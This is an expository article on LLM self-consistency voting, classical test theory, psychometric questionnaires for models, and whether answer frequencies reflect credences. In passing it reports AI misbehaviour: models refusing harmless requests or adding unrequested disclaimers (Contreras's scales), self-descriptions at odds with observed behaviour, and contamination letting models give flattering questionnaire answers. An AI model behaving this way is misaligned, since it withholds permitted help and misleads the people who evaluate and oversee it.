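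Li and Long sampled nine answers to each problem in the same MATH-500 set from two stronger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer won the vote outright on 28.4% of the problems for the first model and 27.2% for the second. On most of these problems, none of the nine answers was right. For each model, on 6.6% of all problems, at least one answer was right but a wrong one got more votes. Li and Long cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have kept the models from reaching some right answers.

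Voting selects wrong answers more often on harder questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

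These results are compatible because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. A right answer that is not the most common always has a probability below one half, so voting can't lower accuracy on any question by more than 50 points in the long run. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

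Bahuguna tried to avoid the losses by trusting the vote only when agreement was high, sampling eight answers first and taking more only if fewer than 75% of them agreed. This saved some computation but was no more accurate than always voting over 64 answers. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

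### Reasoning and concentrated errors

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, could isolate this effect because the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested both models in each mode, along with four other models, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each of these eight setups, or 74,944 answers in all.

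The measure was the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Suppose four of a model's eight answers are wrong, and three of these are 12 while the fourth is 15. Three of the six possible pairs of wrong answers match, so the probability is 0.5. For Qwen3-32B, the average rose from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.49 with it on for MATH-500, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for GPQA Diamond. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five tests.

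A model gets fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, and those problems are probably harder, so the comparison might reflect the problems rather than the reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. One of the ten comparisons then had too few problems to use, and the other nine still showed more concentrated errors with reasoning on. However, many of the individual estimates are imprecise, and all of them come from one family of models.

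More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, because a popular wrong answer is harder to outvote than several scattered ones. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

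Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none reliably beat a simple count. Weighted and simple votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only slightly more than half the time.

### Panels of different models

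A majority vote among different models, which might be used to correct one model's repeated mistakes, can be less accurate than the best of those models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from at least 11 developers' product lines, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

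When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, two models would have matched only a third of the time. The models agreed partly because they all lacked the same information. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document they had not received, or to a court ruling too recent for their training data.

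The vote still did much better than a typical model. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and only four beat the vote. Someone who did not know which models were best would have gained about nine percentage points by voting instead of picking one at random. The vote removed mistakes that only a minority of the models made and kept those that most of them shared. Bay and Yearick cite a similar result for nine different models that judged other models' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about two independent judges.

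### What the limit is a fact about

When one model is rerun many times under fixed settings, the vote converges to the answer that model is most likely to give, provided no two answers tie for first place. A panel of different models has no single answer distribution to converge to. The winner depends on which models are on the panel, so replacing a few of them can change the result even though no individual model has changed.

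The procedure must also specify which answers count as the same. Suppose in the example with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, answer A is one half, and the model writes it as "1/2" in 25% of runs and as "0.5" in 20%. A program that counts these as different answers will return B, the right answer, because B's 35% is the largest share, whereas one that counts them as equal will return A. Li and Long therefore treat the prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for reading off answers and the rule for breaking ties as a single "recipe", and measure the error rate of the whole recipe.

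Measuring a vote's error rate requires questions with known answers. One test used 659 grade-school problems to choose how many GPT-4.1-mini answers to include in each vote, and settled on five. The vote was wrong on 3.9% of these problems and 3.9% of a second set. The first set alone was enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on problems of the same kind was below 10.9%. Correcting an error in the answer key could change a vote from wrong to right, even though the model would still give each answer as often as before.

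## True scores from asking the same subject again and again

Psychologists often measure attitudes, personality traits, and other things for which nobody has an answer key. Instead, they ask what a person's answers would average if they could put the same question to that person an unlimited number of times. Classical test theory, the standard mathematical theory of psychological tests, calls this average the person's true score. Despite the name, the definition does not guarantee that the average is the truth about the person.

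### Mr Brown and the United Nations

Lord and Novick set out the theory in a 1968 textbook, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*. They explained the true score with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reproduce in *Functional Thought Experiments* (2002). Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, brainwashes him so that he forgets the question, and asks again. Mr Brown is unsure how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the share of yeses estimates the probability that he says yes.

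If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, this probability is also Mr Brown's expected score, meaning his average over unlimited rounds. The theory defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score, and error as whatever is left over:

observed score = true score + error

Suppose that Mr Brown says yes 70% of the time. His true score is 0.7, although each answer scores either 1 for yes or 0 for no. The error is +0.3 when he says yes and −0.7 when he says no, so the average error is zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0). This would be true of any subject, because the theory defines error as the difference between a score and the subject's average.

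Psychologists borrowed this scheme from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings. If many small, independent disturbances cause the differences, the errors tend to cancel, and the mean of the readings is close to the planet's actual position. In 1888 Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the marks on student essays in the same way, with the mean judgement of competent critics as the true mark.

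People are harder to measure repeatedly than planets. Someone who hears the same question a hundred times remembers earlier answers, learns from them and gets tired, so the answers are not independent. Most people also take a psychological test only once. Test theorists needed a probability distribution for each person to define measurement error, but they couldn't get one from real answers, so they imagined brainwashing the person between repetitions of the question.

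In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom points out that the astronomer's assumption that errors cancel could be false, for instance if the telescope is misaligned. This possibility was lost when the theory borrowed the assumption, because Lord and Novick made it true by definition. In their sense, even a misaligned telescope has a true score, which is the wrong position its readings average out to.

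### Running the thought experiment on a language model

Rerunning a language model from a fresh context follows Lazarsfeld's procedure almost literally, because the model cannot remember its previous answers or get tired. If it answers yes in 70 of 100 runs, its estimated true score is 0.7. With more runs, the average converges to the true score, whereas a majority vote converges to yes.

Other versions of the thought experiment are even closer to what users of language models do. Borsboom quotes one by the psychologist William Rozeboom, who imagined making many replicas of each person and testing every replica once.

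Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared such averages with the expected scores. Contreras gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items, each 30 times in separate conversations. For seven of the models, the probability of each possible answer is also available, so Contreras could calculate the expected score directly. The averages over 30 runs correlated with the calculated scores at 0.999.

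An attempt to start fresh can fail unnoticed. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some research software stores an answer and returns it when it receives the same question. Providers may also update a model without notice, and chat websites may carry over memories from earlier conversations. Even when nothing goes wrong, rerunning a model that keeps no memory between conversations shows only how much its answers vary, whereas psychologists retest people to find out whether a trait lasts.

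Borsboom also asks what is supposed to change between one round of brainwashing and the next. If nothing changes, it is a mystery why Mr Brown's answer does. If anything may change, he might be answering under water or during a game of tennis. If only some things may change, whoever chooses them decides what counts as error.

Random draws explain why a language model's answers differ between runs, but a researcher must still choose which conditions to hold fixed. Suppose a model says yes in 90% of runs when the prompt lists "yes" before "no", and in 50% of runs when it lists "no" first. A researcher who always lists "yes" first will find a true score of 0.9. One who randomizes the order will find 0.7 and will count the effect of the order as error. Both values are well-defined, but they are true scores for different procedures.

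*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Thousands of reruns with either set of labels would give a precise average, but the two averages would still indicate different preferences.

### Why the true score need not be the attribute

Any procedure that produces a number has a true score, however silly the procedure. Borsboom's example is a test with three items: a statement about wanting to be a military leader, a piece of arithmetic, and a statement about being over six feet tall. The tester adds up the scores and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Most people would get nearly the same result every time, and different people would get different results, so the test would look very precise even though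 it presumably measures nothing of interest.

A true score belongs to a person and a test together. Two intelligence tests define two true scores for the same person, and classical test theory alone has no satisfactory way to express the idea that both measure the same intelligence. Borsboom concludes that the true score is at most a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. It describes how someone would answer this test, on average, over the imagined repetitions. He considers it an odd disposition because nobody can carry out those repetitions on a person. Anyone can rerun a language model, though, so its true score can be tested. A score of 0.7 predicts about 700 yeses in the next 1,000 reruns.

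Many textbooks and researchers instead take the true score to be the attribute the test is meant to measure. Lord and Novick called this the platonic interpretation and warned against it. Borsboom shows where it fails with an example adapted from theirs. Suppose doctors can confirm Alzheimer's only by autopsy and must use an imperfect test on living patients. The test detects the disease in 80% of patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 30% of those who do not. A diagnosis is scored 1 and any other result 0.

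A patient with the disease then has a true score of 0.8, and one without it has a true score of 0.3. The attribute itself is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Repeating the test on a patient with the disease would give a more precise estimate of 0.8, but the estimate would not get closer to 1. If we call 1 and 0 the true scores, the errors average −0.2 for patients with the disease and +0.3 for the others. This breaks the theory's rules that errors average zero and do not depend on the attribute.

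The average can still be useful. A doctor who knew these error rates could repeat the test and see whether a patient's average was approaching 0.8 or 0.3. But the doctor would need autopsies of earlier patients to learn the error rates, because repeating the test could not reveal them, however many times it was done. Similarly, a model with a true score of 0.7 might be in one of two states, and linking the score to that state would take evidence from outside the reruns. Whether 0.7 could instead be the model's credence is a separate question.

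Borsboom allows that the true score and the attribute coincide when the test is already known to be valid, the attribute is stable, the readings vary continuously, and many independent causes produce the deviations. Measurements of the planet's position meet these conditions, but he believes no psychological measurement does.

### What averaging improves

Test theory has separate terms for the precision of a score and its meaning. Score reliability is the share of the variation in scores across a population that is due to stable differences between its members:

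score reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

This differs from what engineers call reliability, which is a correctness rate and needs an outside standard. Validity is whether a score measures what it is said to measure.

Suppose that a questionnaire has a score reliability of 0.5 in some population, so that true scores and errors vary equally. Give both a variance of 1. A researcher now averages k parallel tests, meaning tests on which each person has the same true score and equally large, independent errors. The variance of the true scores stays at 1, but the variance of the errors falls to 1/k. With ten tests, the score reliability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the score reliability of one test:

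kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose also that scores on the single questionnaire correlate 0.30 with an outside criterion, such as supervisors' ratings of the same people. Averaging reduces the noise that was hiding part of the relationship, so this correlation rises too, in proportion to the square root of the scores' reliability. For ten tests, it becomes 0.30 × √(0.91/0.5), or about 0.40.

| Parallel tests averaged | Score reliability | Correlation with the criterion |
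|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The limit of 0.42 is the correlation between the true score and the criterion. If the questionnaire mainly measures how much people want to make a good impression, averaging will produce a very precise measure of that wish.

The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a study that gave language models the Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into personality types. The order of the answer options affected the results, but after 30 assessments every model's results were consistent across the different orders. Averaging made the results more stable, but that stability is not evidence that a model has a personality type. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* compares such scores to the readings of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer shows its highest marking every time,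 although the water is much hotter.

### Score reliability among copies

Score reliability depends on the population as well as the test. A bathroom scale might have errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Among adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, its score reliability would be 225/226, or more than 0.99. Among jockeys whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 kg, it would be 0.5. The scale is equally accurate in both groups, but the jockeys differ less from one another.

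Among reruns of one language model, the differences shrink to nothing. All the runs have the same weights, prompt and settings, so they share a true score, and the variance of their true scores is zero. There are then two possibilities:

- If the answers vary, the score reliability is zero. When the model says yes with probability 0.7, for instance, the observed scores have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0/0.21 = 0.
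- If the answers never vary, the score reliability is 0/0, which is undefined.

The true score is well-defined whether or not the model's answers vary. It is 0.7 if the model says yes 70% of the time, and 1 if it always says yes. A score reliability of zero among copies is not a defect in the test, because the copies have no stable differences for it to detect. Borsboom notes that the score reliability of a test is also zero for any single person.

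Many studies of language models instead use "reliability" to mean the share of answers that stay the same when the researcher repeats or slightly changes the test. This share is defined even for a single model. At temperature zero, it is often close to 1 when the researcher repeats the test unchanged, although score reliability for the same runs may be undefined.

Score reliability is meaningful only for a population of systems that differ. Contreras used the 25 models as the population and weighted them equally, however many times each had answered. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did not calculate Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of score reliability, because it was unclear what a proper sample of individuals would be. In a review of the field, Lin warns against counting 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants.

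### Human questionnaires on language models

Several recent studies have tested whether questionnaires designed for people are reliable and valid for language models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found mostly favourable results for four older models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 passed all its validity checks, LLaMA-2 failed one, and the newer model in each family did better than its predecessor. Some of this evidence, such as Cronbach's alpha, measures how consistent a model's answers are with one another, and consistent answers may not match how the model behaves.

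Jung and colleagues, who compared models' answers with their behaviour, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, with five runs each. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 144 people. For most models, at least 75% of answers stayed the same when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers stayed the same on the sexism questionnaire, and none of Gemma 3 1B's did on the racism questionnaire.

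The scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, which treats women as pure but in need of protection (0.43). Those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

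Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or even negatively with behaviour in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women often used stereotypically feminine language, such as praise for a "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but more racial bias in the neighbourhoods they recommended.

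These results leave two other explanations open. The measures of behaviour may be poor, since the one for sexism only counted words from fixed lists. Or questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong things, in which case one written for language models might work better.

Contreras's study addresses both. Its items describe language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. A hundred of them formed five scales (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' responses to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample for the same five qualities.

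The correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was only 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although 25 models are too few to measure any single correlation well. It was −0.14 for guardedness, the quality people rated most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded.

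More reruns would hardly have helped, because each score was already an average over 30 runs. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies in another format, describing a situation and offering four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If each format has its own true score, as Borsboom argues, the rankings can differ even when both sets of averages are precise.

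Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a possible reason why stable scores can mislead. They gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in controlling emotions all correlated strongly with this dimension. The dimension seems to reflect partly how readily a model agrees with statements about inner experiences and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. A model might therefore score high on empathy because it is willing to describe itself as having feelings. This explanation is incomplete, since six properties of the items, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly each item correlated with the dimension.

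Researchers also use language models to stand in for human respondents, and can compare the models' answers with real ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real people from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships in the human data, but statistical methods without a language model did as well or better. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, answers from 10 of the models matched the structure of the human answers no better than chance.

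Models may also know the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that they had memorised items from well-known questionnaires and the rules for scoring them. When given a target score for an item, the more advanced models could choose an answer that missed it by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. A model with this knowledge could give the same flattering answers in every rerun, so its average would be very stable.

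## Whether answer frequencies measure degrees of belief

Suppose again that a model answers yes in 70 of 100 reruns. Its true score is about 0.7, which predicts how often it will say yes in future reruns. Many researchers go further and treat 0.7 as the model's credence that the answer is yes.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls the underlying assumption sampling faithfulness. Under this assumption, the probability that a model gives an answer, at the temperature the researcher uses, equals the model's credence that the answer is correct. Researchers usually rely on this without stating it. But the two probabilities concern different things. The answers vary because a program draws tokens at random, while a credence concerns uncertainty about the world, where no random draw decides which answer is right.

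If a hundred copies of a system each have a credence of 0.7 in a claim, 70 of them need not say yes when asked whether it is true. Someone who is 70% sure that a train leaves at noon, and wants to be right as often as possible, should say noon whenever asked. A hundred people in that position would all say noon. For only about 70 to say it, each would have to choose an answer at random in proportion to their confidence.

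Capable language models seem to behave more like the people who always say noon, at least when they make decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models to decide, for example, whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They used each model's answers to estimate the probability it assigned to the disease. In weaker models, the chance of a yes rose gradually with this probability, while in stronger ones it came closer to jumping from near zero to near one at a threshold. The share of yeses from a model that jumps this way shows whether the probability it assigns is above or below the threshold, but very little about how far.

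### Counting answers, reading probabilities and asking for a number

A researcher can also read the probability of "yes" directly from the network's output instead of counting answers. If the answer is a single word, this gives the exact value that the count estimates. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured models' belief in invented and fictional entities both ways, and the results correlated at 0.974. Counting made the differences between entities look sharper, and the output probabilities overstated how far the models believed in fictional ones. The two methods should agree closely because the sampled answers are draws from those same probabilities, so their agreement is not evidence that either one measures a credence.

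Asking a model how confident it is differs from counting its answers. A model could say yes in all 100 runs and report 80% confidence each time. Keeling and Street object that the reported number also comes from random draws, so one report cannot directly reveal a credence. They allow that many reports might do better. If 95% is the most frequent reply in 100 runs and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 95%. But this inference also relies on answer frequencies, in this case for a question about confidence.

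Matta and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,500 factual questions with a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They scored each method by the chance that a right answer would get a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The share of 16 sampled answers scored 0.825. Reading the probability of "True" when the model checked its own answer scored 0.596, and asking the model for a number scored 0.559. These two methods scored lower because they gave almost every answer a confidence near the extremes.

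Sampling was therefore by far the best guide to whether this model was right, which is a reason to use it. But a number can predict correctness without being a degree of belief. Keeling and Street cite other researchers' warning that a model could be well calibrated, with 80% of its "80% confident" claims true, just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

### What temperature does to the frequency

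Keeling and Street's main objection to counting answers concerns the settings. The network gives each token k a raw score x_k, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σᵢ exp(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. If only yes and no are possible, the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, leaving

p(yes) / p(no) = exp((x_yes − x_no) / T)

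If the model outputs "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of "yes" are 7 to 3. At temperature T, they are (7/3)^(1/T).

| Temperature | Odds of yes to no | Share of yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4,784 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 84% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 52% |

The weights and the question are the same in every row. If the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the weights, so choosing a different temperature should not change it. Yet the choice of temperature can move the frequency of yes almost anywhere between 50% and 100%. Only the order of the answers stays the same, with yes more frequent than no at every temperature.

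The sampling method has a similar effect. In top-p sampling, the program selects tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a threshold p, then draws only from those. With a threshold of 0.6, the probability of "yes" alone passes the threshold, so the model answers yes in every run.

### Whether the training temperature is special

Keeling and Street partly answer their own objection. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1. Training repeatedly corrects the probabilities that the network produces at this setting, so these are the model's learned estimates, and other temperatures distort them. A threshold of p = 1 keeps every token available for sampling. If a researcher uses both settings, the frequencies at least reflect what the model learned rather than the user's preferences.

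Keeling and Street accept this as a way to avoid distortion but see no positive reason to think the frequencies track credences. Nobody has described a mechanism that would make a model with a credence of 0.7 answer yes in 70% of its runs.

If a model has only learned to predict text, its probabilities are estimates of what people write. If 70% of the documents that raise a question answer it with "yes", a good predictor should give "yes" a probability of about 0.7. That estimate would be sensible even if the network also contained better information about the right answer.

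Most models that people use have gone through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. After that, the probabilities at temperature 1 are no longer simply estimates of how a text continues. Suppose raters reward every right answer equally and give nothing for a wrong one. A model that could be only 70% sure of yes would get the most reward by always saying yes, so successful training would push the frequency of yes towards 100%. Matta and colleagues cite a finding in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 that this kind of training made the model less well calibrated.

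Reasoning before the answer adds another difficulty, because the temperature applies to every draw along the way and can change which answer is most common. For one-word answers, it changes only the size of the lead. For example, a model might begin its reasoning with approach A, which leads to no, with probability 0.4, or with approach B or C, which both lead to yes, with probability 0.3 each. At temperature 1, it answers yes 60% of the time. At 0.25, it picks approach A more often and answers yes only 39% of the time. Near zero, it almost always answers no.

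Researchers have not settled on temperature 1. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, found no consensus in earlier work on the best temperature for estimating uncertainty, and used their models' default settings. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, where the two-option model in the table would answer yes 84% of the time.

### From the word "yes" to a proposition

Output probabilities belong to words, while credences concern propositions, so a rule has to connect them. Suppose that a model reads "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and its possible replies have these probabilities:

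- "Yes", 0.35
- other ways of agreeing, such as "sure", 0.07
- "No" and other ways of disagreeing, 0.18
- "probably", 0.12
- anything else, including irrelevant words, 0.28

Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning answer probabilities into a degree of belief. The first uses the probability of "Yes" alone, which is 0.35, but this leaves out other ways of agreeing. The second adds those, giving 0.42, which is still too low because irrelevant words take up some of the probability. The third divides agreement by agreement plus disagreement, giving 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. They reject this rule too, because it leaves out "probably", which plainly expresses an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine the probabilities of "Yes" (0.35) and "probably" (0.12) into a single degree of belief.

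Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the third rule. They propose that a model's credence in a proposition p is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree when the model reads "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. For practical purposes, counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough.

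They deliberately leave out hedged replies. A model that says it is certain should have a high credence, but one can check this only if the credence does not already depend on such phrases. They would treat "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p with a comment on the speaker's state, and count only the assertion.

By definition, the model's tendency to agree is its credence, provided that it has beliefs at all, so no separate mechanism has to link a hidden credence to the answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to match the text rather than the truth. Training for truthfulness could give a model beliefs.

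They acknowledge that the definition covers only what they call revealed belief, and that it gives the wrong result for a model that lies. It also does not require a model's credences in p and in not-p to add up to 1. They regard a model whose credences don't add up to 1 as irrational, like a person with inconsistent beliefs, rather than as lacking credences.

Rewording is a harder problem, because the definition specifies one form of question. Matta and colleagues asked their model about each of 1,500 facts in two wordings and measured its confidence by counting answers. Confidence differed between the two wordings by 0.163 on average. Chance must explain part of this difference, because each confidence figure came from at most 16 answers. If we read the frequencies as credences, the rest is a difference between credences in the same proposition.

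### Two populations behind one frequency

Even with the wording and settings fixed, a frequency of 70% can come from different kinds of groups. Each of 100 copies might be 70% likely to say yes, or 70 of them might be settled on yes and 30 on no. Asked once each, both groups would give about 70 yeses. No analysis of those answers can tell the groups apart, because each copy has answered only once.

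Asking each copy twice can distinguish undecided copies from settled ones, as long as the second answer does not depend on the first. An undecided copy that says yes with probability 0.7 gives the same answer twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a settled copy always does. Ten copies would often be enough to tell the difference, since the chance that ten undecided copies all repeat their first answers is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

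Many groups lie somewhere in between. If the copies' individual tendencies to say yes average 0.7 and have variance V, the probability that a copy's two answers agree is

0.7² + 0.3² + 2V = 0.58 + 2V

V is 0 when all the copies have the same tendency and 0.21 when every copy is settled. If half the copies say yes 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, V is 0.04 and the answers agree 66% of the time.

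### When it is possible to ask a copy twice

Within one conversation, a language model reads its first answer before giving its second. To get independent answers, an experimenter must return the copy to its state before the first answer.

All reruns start with the same probability of eventually saying yes. If 70 runs come to believe yes and 30 come to believe no, they do so only after random draws have made them differ. To look for such differences, a researcher can let each run write some reasoning, stop it before it answers, and then generate several answers from each saved text. This requires access to the reasoning and the ability to resume from it, so someone who sees only final answers cannot do it.

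Smolin and Wilder ran this experiment with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They used 30 cases in each of three areas. For each case, they had the model write several separate pieces of reasoning about the likelihood of some claim, such as that a particular player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. After each piece, they asked repeatedly for a probability. They did not ask for a number in the reasoning itself, because the later answers might have just repeated it.

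About half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences between pieces of reasoning, and the other half came from differences between answers that followed the same piece. For a yes-or-no question with 70% yeses, an even split like this would make V 0.105, and two answers from the same copy would agree 79% of the time. The runs therefore differed from one another, but their reasoning did not fully settle their answers. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to an individual run rather than to the model as a whole. Still, answers from one run usually helped to predict another's, so runs of the same model had much in common.

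Agreement within a copy shows that something has settled its answer, but that something may not be a belief. A program that picked yes or no at random, stored the result and repeated it would give the same answer every time. A weighted coin would also match the undecided copies, with an agreement rate of 58%.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach uses the spread of the answers instead of the share of one of them. Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, so the researcher first groups them by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, is

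H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and about 0.61 (using natural logarithms) when the answers split 70 to 30 between two meanings. A split of 30 to 70 gives the same value, so semantic entropy measures overall uncertainty rather than belief in any particular answer.

Semantic entropy became a prominent way to detect hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues showed that it catches a subset of hallucinations called confabulations, and later researchers built versions that use a model's internal activity and need less computation. *BEACON* (2026) found that semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 on one newer test, where 0.5 is chance.

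The main weakness of treating answer frequencies as degrees of belief is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looked at questions on which models had hallucinated and counted how often all the sampled answers meant the same thing, which makes the semantic entropy zero. The proportion ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. If frequencies were degrees of belief, the models would have been certain of falsehoods in these cases.

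That may be true of some of them, but the token probabilities often suggested otherwise. Among questions with zero semantic entropy, a score based on those probabilities showed more uncertainty for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets. The two groups overlapped heavily, so this score could not reliably detect hallucinations either. Still, semantic entropy put the uncertainty at zero and the probability-based score did not, even for the same model and question.

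Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. Wu and colleagues had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of model answers were, and compared the ratings with four common automatic measures of similarity. The best measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.75. The measures did worse on questions from real users than on questions about short stories. The frequency of a long, open-ended answer therefore depends partly on who or what decides which answers match.

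### Coherence across related questions

Degrees of belief should be consistent with one another. Answering "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" takes two steps, while "In which country was David Fincher born?" requires only the second. Anyone who answers the two-step question correctly by working through both steps can also answer the one-step question, so confidence in the two-step answer should not be higher. Matta and colleagues tested pairs like this, measuring confidence by counting answers, and found that their model was more confident about the two-step question 31% of the time.

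This kind of result could mean that the model's credences are incoherent, or that they are coherent but the frequencies fail to measure them. With 16 answers to each question, chance would also produce some reversals. The other two methods appeared to do better only because they gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, which leaves little room for a violation.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a stricter test on seven recent models, using stated probabilities. Suppose that a news source is either careful or careless. If a model puts the chance that it is careful at 0.6, and the chance that its report is true at 0.9 for a careful source and 0.5 for a careless one, the overall chance that the report is true should be

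0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the value implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by an average of 1.9 points.

Other models were less coherent. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, but for different reasons. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's mismatches mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over many answers would remove much of the mismatch. Gemini's tended to stay on the same side of zero, which more reruns would not fix. In every model, larger mismatches went with less accurate answers.

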